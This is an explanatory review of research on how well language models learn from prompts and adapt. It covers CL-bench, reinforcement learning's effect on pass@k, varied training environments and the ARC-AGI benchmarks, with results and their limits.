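Sorting characters or fitting a rule to four numbers is far simpler than learning from a manual or a body of law. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test. Specialists wrote 500 documents or collections of material containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered existing facts, and used recent or obscure material. Each document or collection took about 20 hours to prepare, including its tasks.

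The benchmark has 1,899 tasks in four categories: applying specialist knowledge, using an unfamiliar system of rules, following a procedure, and finding patterns in data and simulated environments. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and contain everything a model needs. Without this material, the model that Dou and colleagues tested had to rely on memory and solved less than 1% of the tasks.

The specialists also wrote 31,607 yes-or-no criteria, or about 17 per task, and a model solves a task only if its answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1 did the grading. It agreed with two other AI graders more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its judgments found over 90% of them accurate. These were the results at release:

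| Model | All tasks | Finding patterns and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 12.6% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 8.0% |

Models can score this low even if they learned much more than a fifth of the material, because a task counts as solved only when a model meets every criterion. If a task has 17 criteria and a model meets each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it meets all of them only about 17% of the time, which is close to the average score of 17.2%. Real errors probably cluster, so this is only an illustration.

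One published failure involves a fictional drone delivery service. The user wanted to send hazardous material in gusting wind and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative plan left out the airspace clearance request documented in the manual, as well as the drone's number and destination. It met two of the four criteria. The model had clearly learned something from the manual but could not turn it into a complete plan.

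In 55% to 66% of failed answers, the model ignored relevant material in the prompt, and in 60% to 66% it used the material wrongly (both could happen in the same answer). Higher-scoring models tended to ignore less, but they misused material about as often as the others. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports a similar problem. About 95% of the requirements it examined could be traced to the task or its supporting material, most of them to explicit statements. Yet twelve methods for helping models use this material improved little on giving them all of it.

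The newer GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1, and Dou and colleagues found that it often lost track of long chains of reasoning or broke rules in the material. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. In the analysis by input length, every model shown scored lower on longer inputs, although longer material may also come with harder tasks.

Reliable scores for later models are scarce. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench*, an automatically generated ranking, puts Tencent's Hy3 first with 23.8% and MiniMax M3 second with 20.5%. The ranking is incomplete, since GPT-5.1's release score would have placed second, and it is dated December 2026, which is still in the future. It is therefore poor evidence that progress has stopped, and it does not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

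The ten models tested at CL-bench's release were only 10.5 points apart. Differences in points are misleading here, though such results are often taken to show that models differ less in learning from a prompt than in the abilities standard benchmarks measure. GPT-5.1 solved about twice as many tasks for each one it failed as DeepSeek V3.2 did. On a standard benchmark, the same ratio would separate scores of 80% and 89%. CL-bench's main results include no standard benchmark scores for these models, so they cannot show whether the models really differ less in learning from a prompt.

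### Training models to track changing information

In *EvolveScaler*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower skill of tracking information that changes within a prompt. For example, a model might have to say who scored the most goals after reading football commentary in which a goal is reported and later disallowed. They described 117 kinds of changing situations and had a language model write a simulator for each. Each simulator generates a sequence of events, turns it into text and calculates the correct answer, so the answer does not depend on another model's judgment.

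Models differed much more on the hardest group of tasks, with up to about 1,200 events, than on CL-bench. Across 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting, average scores ranged from 59.0% to 81.7% on the shortest sequences and from 4.8% to 59.3% on the longest. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and GLM-5.1 were less than 4 points apart on the shortest but almost 50 points apart on the longest. Models with similar scores on short tests can therefore differ greatly in how well they use a long prompt.

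These differences do not isolate the effect of model size, because the models also differ in training and in how long they reason. GPT-5.5 scored 37.9% on the longest sequences at its medium reasoning setting and 59.3% at its highest. About half of the errors that Zhao and colleagues classified came from adding up changes incorrectly, so the test measures careful bookkeeping as much as learning.

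A small Tencent model provides the more useful result for separating the effects of size and training. The researchers trained it on up to 6,000 of their examples with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. They then tested it on eight separately constructed benchmarks, whose tasks were not in the training data. Tencent also developed two of these benchmarks, CL-bench and its companion CL-bench Life, with Fudan University. CL-bench Life has 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and activity records.

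| Benchmark | Before training | After 6,000 examples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 49.88 | 59.38 | 9.50 |
| MRCR | 15.09 | 22.68 | 7.59 |
| MultiChallenge | 43.22 | 50.55 | 7.33 |
| AA-LCR | 50.67 | 57.08 | 6.41 |
| InverseIF | 51.93 | 56.82 | 4.89 |
| CL-bench | 7.15 | 9.48 | 2.33 |
| IFBench | 43.95 | 46.05 | 2.10 |
| CL-bench Life | 3.46 | 5.31 | 1.85 |
| Average | 33.17 | 38.42 | 5.25 |

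All eight scores rose although the model stayed the same size. The largest gain was on MARS, which closely resembles some of the training examples because it uses sports commentary. Similarity between tasks probably matters, as in the early transfer studies. No comparison model received the same amount of reinforcement learning on unrelated data, so some of the improvement could come from extra training in general.

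The average kept rising as the number of examples grew, by 1.85 points from 200 to 2,000 and by another 0.97 from 2,000 to 6,000. The first increase in data was tenfold and the second only threefold, so the gain per doubling was about the same. On CL-bench, however, the score reached 9.48% after 2,000 examples and did not change after that.

### A limit of scale or of training

Tencent's *Hy3 preview* and the final Hy3 provide another comparison at a fixed size, since both have 295 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active for each token. On the EvolveScaler tasks, the preview averaged 40.5% and the final version 53.9%. Tencent says it improved the post-training data and expanded reinforcement learning between the two versions. Tencent researchers helped create the test, so the final model may have trained on similar tasks. Still, a 13-point improvement without any added parameters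 suggests that model size was not the main obstacle.

A more expensive model is not always better at learning from experience within a prompt, either. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives models sequences of related tasks in which earlier experience can help with later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average reward of 0.196, while Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's more expensive line, had 0.183. The benchmark has only six sequences, so this small difference could be due to chance. Anthropic also does not publish the models' sizes.

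The shortfall seems to result more from what developers trained models to do than from a fixed limit of scale. Dou and colleagues also recommend training on material that models have not seen before, so they have to rely on the prompt. But the evidence from CL-bench that this works is weak. The small Tencent model closed only about 14% of its gap to GPT-5.1, and the rest could be due to size, other training or both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, with and without exercises in learning from the prompt, and compare how much each size gains from the exercises.

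## Reinforcement learning and the range of problems a model can solve

Reinforcement learning, which improved the small Tencent model's use of long prompts, is also a main method for making models better at mathematics and programming. It raises the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. But when the original and trained models each get hundreds of attempts, the original often solves as many problems or more. The usual explanation is that the training makes a model favor solutions it could already find and makes rarer ones less likely. Later work suggests that outside help can extend the range of problems a model solves, and that more varied practice improves its results on new kinds of tasks. Most of these studies measure what a model can solve now, not how well it can learn something new.

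### Training on checkable answers

In this kind of training, the model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

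A common version, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same problem. It calculates an advantage,

A = (r − m)/s,

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, which raises its probability, and each wrong one has about −0.6, which lowers it. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

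### Success over many attempts

Researchers measure the range of problems a model can solve with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, they sample n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, for example, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 78%. A model's score on a benchmark is the average over all problems.

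The ranking of two models can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In a hypothetical test of ten problems, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each problem with a probability of 0.05 per attempt. A tuned model solves six of them with a probability of 0.9 per attempt and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
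| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The tuned model is far better for anyone who needs a good first answer. The base model is ahead when each is given 18 or more attempts, but this is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer among the wrong ones.

It is a simplification to say that the tuned model never solves the four hard problems. If it solved each of them once in a thousand attempts on average, it would score 64% with 100 attempts and 85% with 1,000. A low score at 100 attempts could therefore mean either that the model has lost a solution or that it now finds it only rarely.

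### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly compared three Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a Llama 3.1 model (8 billion) before and after reinforcement learning. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. They also tested two models on programming and one on mathematical questions about images.

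The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the AIME24 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not solved.

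In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps greatly improved pass@1 but hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by 4.4. By then the model had seen each training problem about 29 times, so much of the later training probably fit the model to those particular problems. This is a clear case of diminishing returns, but it may be specific to long training on a small dataset.

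Reinforcement learning did not always narrow the range of problems a model could solve. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning methods, pass@256 on the test problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, all six methods scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts.

### Concentration of probability

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already reach. Training can reward only the answers a model writes, and a model rarely writes anything that its pretraining made very unlikely.

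*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the advantage formula contributes to this. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.05, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 66% of the time. If the probability is 0.001, this happens more than 99% of the time. The hardest problems therefore give the model almost nothing to learn from, while easier ones keep strengthening approaches that already work. All answers come from the same weights, so strengthening common approaches may also suppress a rare one that a hard problem needs. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of Minerva problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

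In another test, the base model gave the trained model's answers about as much probability as its own more likely answers. This supports the explanation, but the test covered only two problems.

The trained model's pass@k is lower than the base model's partly because its answers are less varied. When the researchers made its sampling more random, until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower.

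Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k. The base model could therefore learn new ways to solve problems from examples, but had difficulty finding them through its own attempts.

### Lucky guesses

Success over hundreds of attempts can also be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model might benefit more from luck than one trained with reinforcement learning, because its answers vary more.

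To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, after removing problems that were easy to guess, the base model had valid solutions for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. They excluded one ambiguous case for the base model.

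These judgments may have been generous. Yue and colleagues print as correct a base-model solution to a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model uses the right equation and reaches the right answer, 73. But it gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when adding up the owners and then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel out.

The programming results are stronger evidence because the curves crossed there too, and code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing may exaggerate the base models' advantage on AIME24, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

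Whether a model "can solve" a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues' project page discusses four AIME24 problems that another team's trained model had solved within 64 attempts and its starting model had not. The starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. Making such a rare solution appear within 64 attempts is a large practical improvement, even if the starting model could already produce it. Yue and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, and they accept that larger models and more training data could change the result.

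### Longer training and outside help

ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, is the most direct challenge to their findings. Cai and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model solves. That evidence seems to conflict with the 450-step experiment, in which the range shrank as training continued.

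The difference may depend on what the extra training contains and how researchers control it. Yue and colleagues tried one control, a small penalty for moving away from the base model, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, though the base model still overtook the trained one. Neither change dealt with the repeated use of the same 2,000 problems.

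Cai and colleagues instead helped models with problems they rarely or never solved. To find these problems, they sampled 256 answers to each training problem. They then chose 20 of the problems they found, trained the model on worked solutions from a teacher, and continued with reinforcement learning. They repeated the procedure three times.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A small amount of help can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve after pretraining. But training on the teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone can extend that range. Two of the three benchmarks were AIME sets, where guessing may again affect scores at 256 attempts.

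### More kinds of practice

Developers can also vary the training environments. An environment is a set of rules and a program that generates tasks and checks the results. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding new tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with new rules. The first of these, which the 450-step experiment used, provides the least variety.

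*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a different system from EvolveScaler, automatically turned programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments. In one of them, the model gets a list of numbers and must find the largest total it can reach by reversing the signs at the beginning and end of the list. This environment can generate any number of new lists and make them longer to increase the difficulty.

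SCALER raises the difficulty when the model's success rate is above a target and lowers it when the rate is below. Most groups of answers therefore include both right and wrong ones, so the advantages are not all zero. SCALER also replaces an environment once its difficulty stops rising, and may bring it back later.

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models this way and compared the results with those from three other kinds of reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks and two broader ones, MMLU-Pro and BBEH.

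| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.74 | 35.91 |
| MATH, 7,500 problems | 38.89 | 52.04 |
| DeepMath, 103,000 problems | 39.07 | 51.08 |
| RLVE, an earlier set of environments | 37.80 | 53.52 |
| SCALER | 40.18 | 54.25 |

SCALER had the highest average for both models, but the other kinds of training also produced most of the improvement. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, the larger model rose from 51.60 to 69.19 after training only on MATH, and to 70.00 with SCALER. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore transferred well to other subjects, perhaps partly because the model learned to reason at length and give its answer in the expected form. Varied training mattered more on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the larger model scored 8.10 before training, 10.00 after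 MATH, 14.56 after SCALER and 16.52 after RLVE.

SCALER also improved the larger model more, by 18.3 points compared with 14.4, and eliminated a larger share of its errors (29% compared with 19%). This supports the view that bigger models adapt better. Increasing the number of environments from 8 to 64, 512 and 2,739 gradually improved both models. But Xu and colleagues measured average accuracy, not success over hundreds of attempts, so their results do not settle whether varied training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

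*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) comes closer to testing this. A Llama model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments had a higher pass@10 on programming than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. It also did better on mathematics, which was not part of the training. But pass@10 allows only ten attempts, fewer than base models usually needed to take the lead.

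Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns, at least per training environment. In *Agent-World* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, increasing the number of environments from zero to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments. About half of the average gain came from one test of web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, but its evidence is weak. Its score rose more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

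More environments can also mean more training. *DeliveryGym* (2026), a simulation in which a model plans deliveries in a city, controls for this by using 2,400 attempts in every run. Increasing the pool of tasks in one city from 200 to 144,000 raised the model's income by 47%, and increasing the number of training cities from one to eight raised it by 61%. The variety itself therefore helped, and the seven extra cities helped more than the extra tasks in one city.

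Practice with one kind of variety may not help with another. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training with one object in more scenes improved a robot's results in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the method. With new objects, both methods at first did worse than the original robot model, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew. Training on eight scenes helped more with new scenes than training on eight objects did, and the reverse was true for new objects.

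### Forgetting less than supervised fine-tuning

Pass@k does not measure how much a model forgets during training, and here reinforcement learning has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then measured performance on the new task and on unrelated older ones. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had caused much less forgetting.

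Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to a smaller KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's. They studied it in a small network that had to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives a probability of 50% to "4", 30% to "2" and 20% to "7". Reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy by dropping "7" and scaling up the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%. A supervised dataset might instead require the label "8", which would change the probabilities far more.

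KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small network and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose correct labels that were as close as possible to the network's existing probabilities, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which reinforcement learning tends to do because it learns from the model's own answers. It is unknown whether this relationship between KL divergence and forgetting holds in the largest models.

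This closeness could also explain why new solutions are hard to find. It is compatible with the loss of rare solutions that Yue and colleagues observed, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured ordinary scores on older tasks, not success over hundreds of attempts.

### Range of answers and ability to learn

A model whose pass@256 has fallen finds correct answers to fewer problems, but it would not necessarily need more examples to learn to solve the rest. In the invented test of ten problems, the tuned model might learn the four it never solves just as quickly as the base model if both received worked solutions. Yue and colleagues did not go on to train the base and tuned models on anything new, so their results do not directly measure adaptability. Solving fewer problems could still slow further reinforcement learning, because there would be fewer correct answers to reward.

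*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring adaptation, although it tests post-training as a whole and not reinforcement learning alone. It distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. Examples can bring out an ability the model already has, such as translation. They can also steer the model with information that should change its answers, such as a particular person's earlier survey responses.

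On tasks that required steering, instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were significantly less accurate than their pretrained versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On tests of general abilities, they were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. Post-training therefore seems to weaken one kind of learning from the prompt, perhaps because it gives models strong priors that a few examples cannot override.

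The effect on accuracy can be small, however. When Gemma had to predict individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised its prediction loss from 1.50 to 4.10. Much of this increase probably came from overconfidence, since the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy also grew sharply. Sorensen and colleagues also averaged results over different numbers of examples, so a lower average could mean that a model learned less from each example or that it performed worse to begin with.

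A separate test measured the range of models' answers on 22 tasks with many valid answers. The instruction-tuned models' answers were usually valid, but even with examples in the prompt, the models produced fewer than 30 different valid answers in 100 attempts.

Different training can avoid much of this loss. Sorensen and colleagues' method, also called Spectrum Tuning, trains a pretrained model on prompts that each contain many examples from the same source, such as one person's opinions. The model has to predict each answer from those before it. On new tasks from other sources, the resulting model matched the pretrained model's accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, exceeded it in 3 and fell below it in 2. It also usually produced more distinct valid answers than the pretrained or instruction-tuned versions. But it did worse than the instruction-tuned models on general abilities, so developers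 still lack one method that preserves the strengths of both kinds of model.

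## The ARC-AGI tests: from near zero to saturation

Most of the reinforcement learning studies tested models on the kinds of problems they had trained on. The three ARC-AGI tests come closer to measuring adaptability, because a model has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples or from the results of its own actions. Scores on the first test hardly rose as base language models grew, then climbed quickly when models began to reason at length or to train on each new task. On the third test, the best score under comparable conditions rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. These gains are strong evidence that adaptability has not generally stopped improving, although training on similar puzzles may explain part of them.

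### Two sets of puzzles and a set of games

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each task usually shows about three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker then has two attempts to produce the correct output for a new input grid. In one task, every row of a 3×3 input contains a single grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Every task has its own rule, but the rules require only knowledge that children acquire early, such as simple counting and the idea that objects persist. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

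ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps this format but has more complicated rules, some of which involve several steps in sequence. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC Prize calls the second test fully solvable by humans, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that this only requires at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task to have solved at least part of it. A typical person would not necessarily score 100%.

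ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. In one game, the player moves pieces and mirror lines until the reflected shapes match a target. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

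ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through the companies' servers, and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics by design.

### Slow progress from larger base models

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5%. It adds that companies had by then scaled such models as far as was possible. The winner of a 2020 competition, a program that used no language model, had already scored about 20% on a private set of tasks by trying many combinations of hand-written grid operations.

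ARC Prize's explanation is that a language model stores a huge number of small procedures and retrieves the one that best fits the prompt. More training adds procedures, which raises scores on familiar tasks but does not help when a task needs a procedure the model has never seen. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, but gives no scores.

Three scores near zero are weak evidence about the shape of the curve, even though they seem to show clearly that adaptability rose more slowly than benchmark scores. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so nobody outside the company can calculate the return on it. The strict scoring could also make steady progress look like a long standstill followed by a jump, because one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. If a model gets each cell of a 100-cell grid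 right independently, 95% accuracy per cell produces a correct grid only 0.6% of the time. This rises to 5% at 97% accuracy and 37% at 99%. Real errors cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative.

### Search, reasoning and training at test time

GPT-4o could do much better than 5% without any change to its weights. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes how Ryan Greenblatt had the model write thousands of programs for each task, each one a guess at the rule, and kept those that reproduced the outputs of the solved examples. With 2,048 programs per task, this method scored 43%, according to ARC Prize's analysis of OpenAI's o1 model. The base models in Yue and colleagues' study also solved many more problems when they had hundreds of attempts, but without solved examples to check against, nobody could easily tell which answers were right.

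Accuracy rose by about the same number of points each time the number of programs doubled. Search at test time therefore has diminishing returns too, but it started from a much higher accuracy than scaling up base models did. GPT-4o could often express the right rule given enough attempts, so part of the problem was evidently how people used the model.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 made a related process part of the model. Before answering, these reasoning models write out a long chain of thought in which they can propose a rule, check it and correct themselves. Longer reasoning can use far more computation. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while its more thorough version, Deep Think, used 138,000. Outside software can add further rounds of checking. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% this way, but the cost per task rose about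 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

Another approach, test-time training, temporarily changes the model's weights by fine-tuning it on the solved examples of each new task before it answers. Entries using this method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in the 2024 competition. In 2025, a team from Nvidia won with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a 4-billion-parameter model that cost $0.20 per task. The team also trained its model on many artificially generated puzzles beforehand, so the score does not show how much the model learned from the few examples in each task.

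Commercial models have since come close to the maximum score on both tests. ARC Prize measured o3 at about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The slow progress was therefore limited to one way of building and using language models, and it ended when developers changed the method.

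### Very small networks

Some of the strongest evidence that size is not the only route to progress on ARC-AGI comes from networks far smaller than any commercial language model. Chollet and colleagues report that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The network starts with a provisional answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous notes, and then revises the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Because the same small network does every step, it can carry out a long calculation without more parameters.

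CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle, looking for the shortest description of its grids. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. The method solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Because it had seen no other puzzles, it could infer each rule only from a handful of grids and the assumptions built into the network's design.

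Chollet's definition relates skill to prior experience, so by that standard these results are more impressive than the same scores from a model trained on trillions of tokens. But each network only does grid puzzles, and part of its advantage comes from human design choices that suit those puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model also did much worse on the harder test, where Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter model scored three times as high. The small networks show that a low score on ARC-AGI-1 need not mean a model is too small, but they don't show that a small network could adapt across many kinds of task.

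### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player wins. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, the score for that level is

S = (h/a)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline to complete a level scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. In official tests, however, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions, so the second model would score zero. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%.

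Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The final result is the average over all games. The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason at any length between moves without penalty.

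Published descriptions of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it a few weeks after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* correctly describes the original rule. The new rule took effect on 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

| Period | Human baseline for each level | Maximum score for a level |
|---|---|---|
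| From launch in March 2026 | Second-best of ten first-time players | 100% |
| Since 14 April 2026 | Median of the first-time players who completed the level | 115% |

If an even number of people finished, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 60 actions, and a model takes 80. The model scores about 10% against the original baseline of 25 actions and 25% against the new baseline of 40. ARC Prize made the change because a single lucky run could set the old baseline. The higher maximum lets a player make up for one weak level with better results on others, although completing only some levels still limits the score for the game.

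ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* estimates the effect of both changes at only half a percentage point, but that is large for models scoring below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader at launch. GPT-5.4's published score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which a more lenient formula cannot explain, so something else must also have changed. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model was better.

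The human baseline includes only people who completed the level, so a score of 100% does not represent an average person. ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of the 14 players of another did. momom2, a forum user who reviewed the paper, argues that the scoring is designed to produce high human scores and exaggerate the gap between people and AI. The criticism is fair for comparisons with a typical person, but a gap between 0.5% and anything near 40% would still be very large.

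### The rise in scores during 2026

For its main ranking, ARC Prize gives every model the same instructions and the same simple harness, now called the Standard harness. All scores below come from the semi-private games and use the revised formula.

| Time in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Before late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
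| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow to start, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of their games and found that both models often noticed what an action did but failed to build a usable rule from it, which may explain their low scores. In a game that involves painting a target pattern, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth move that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball, and wasted moves testing that idea.

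Models could also complete a level without understanding the game, so counting completed levels can overstate what they learned. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. This mistake did not matter there, but the model carried it into the second level and got stuck.

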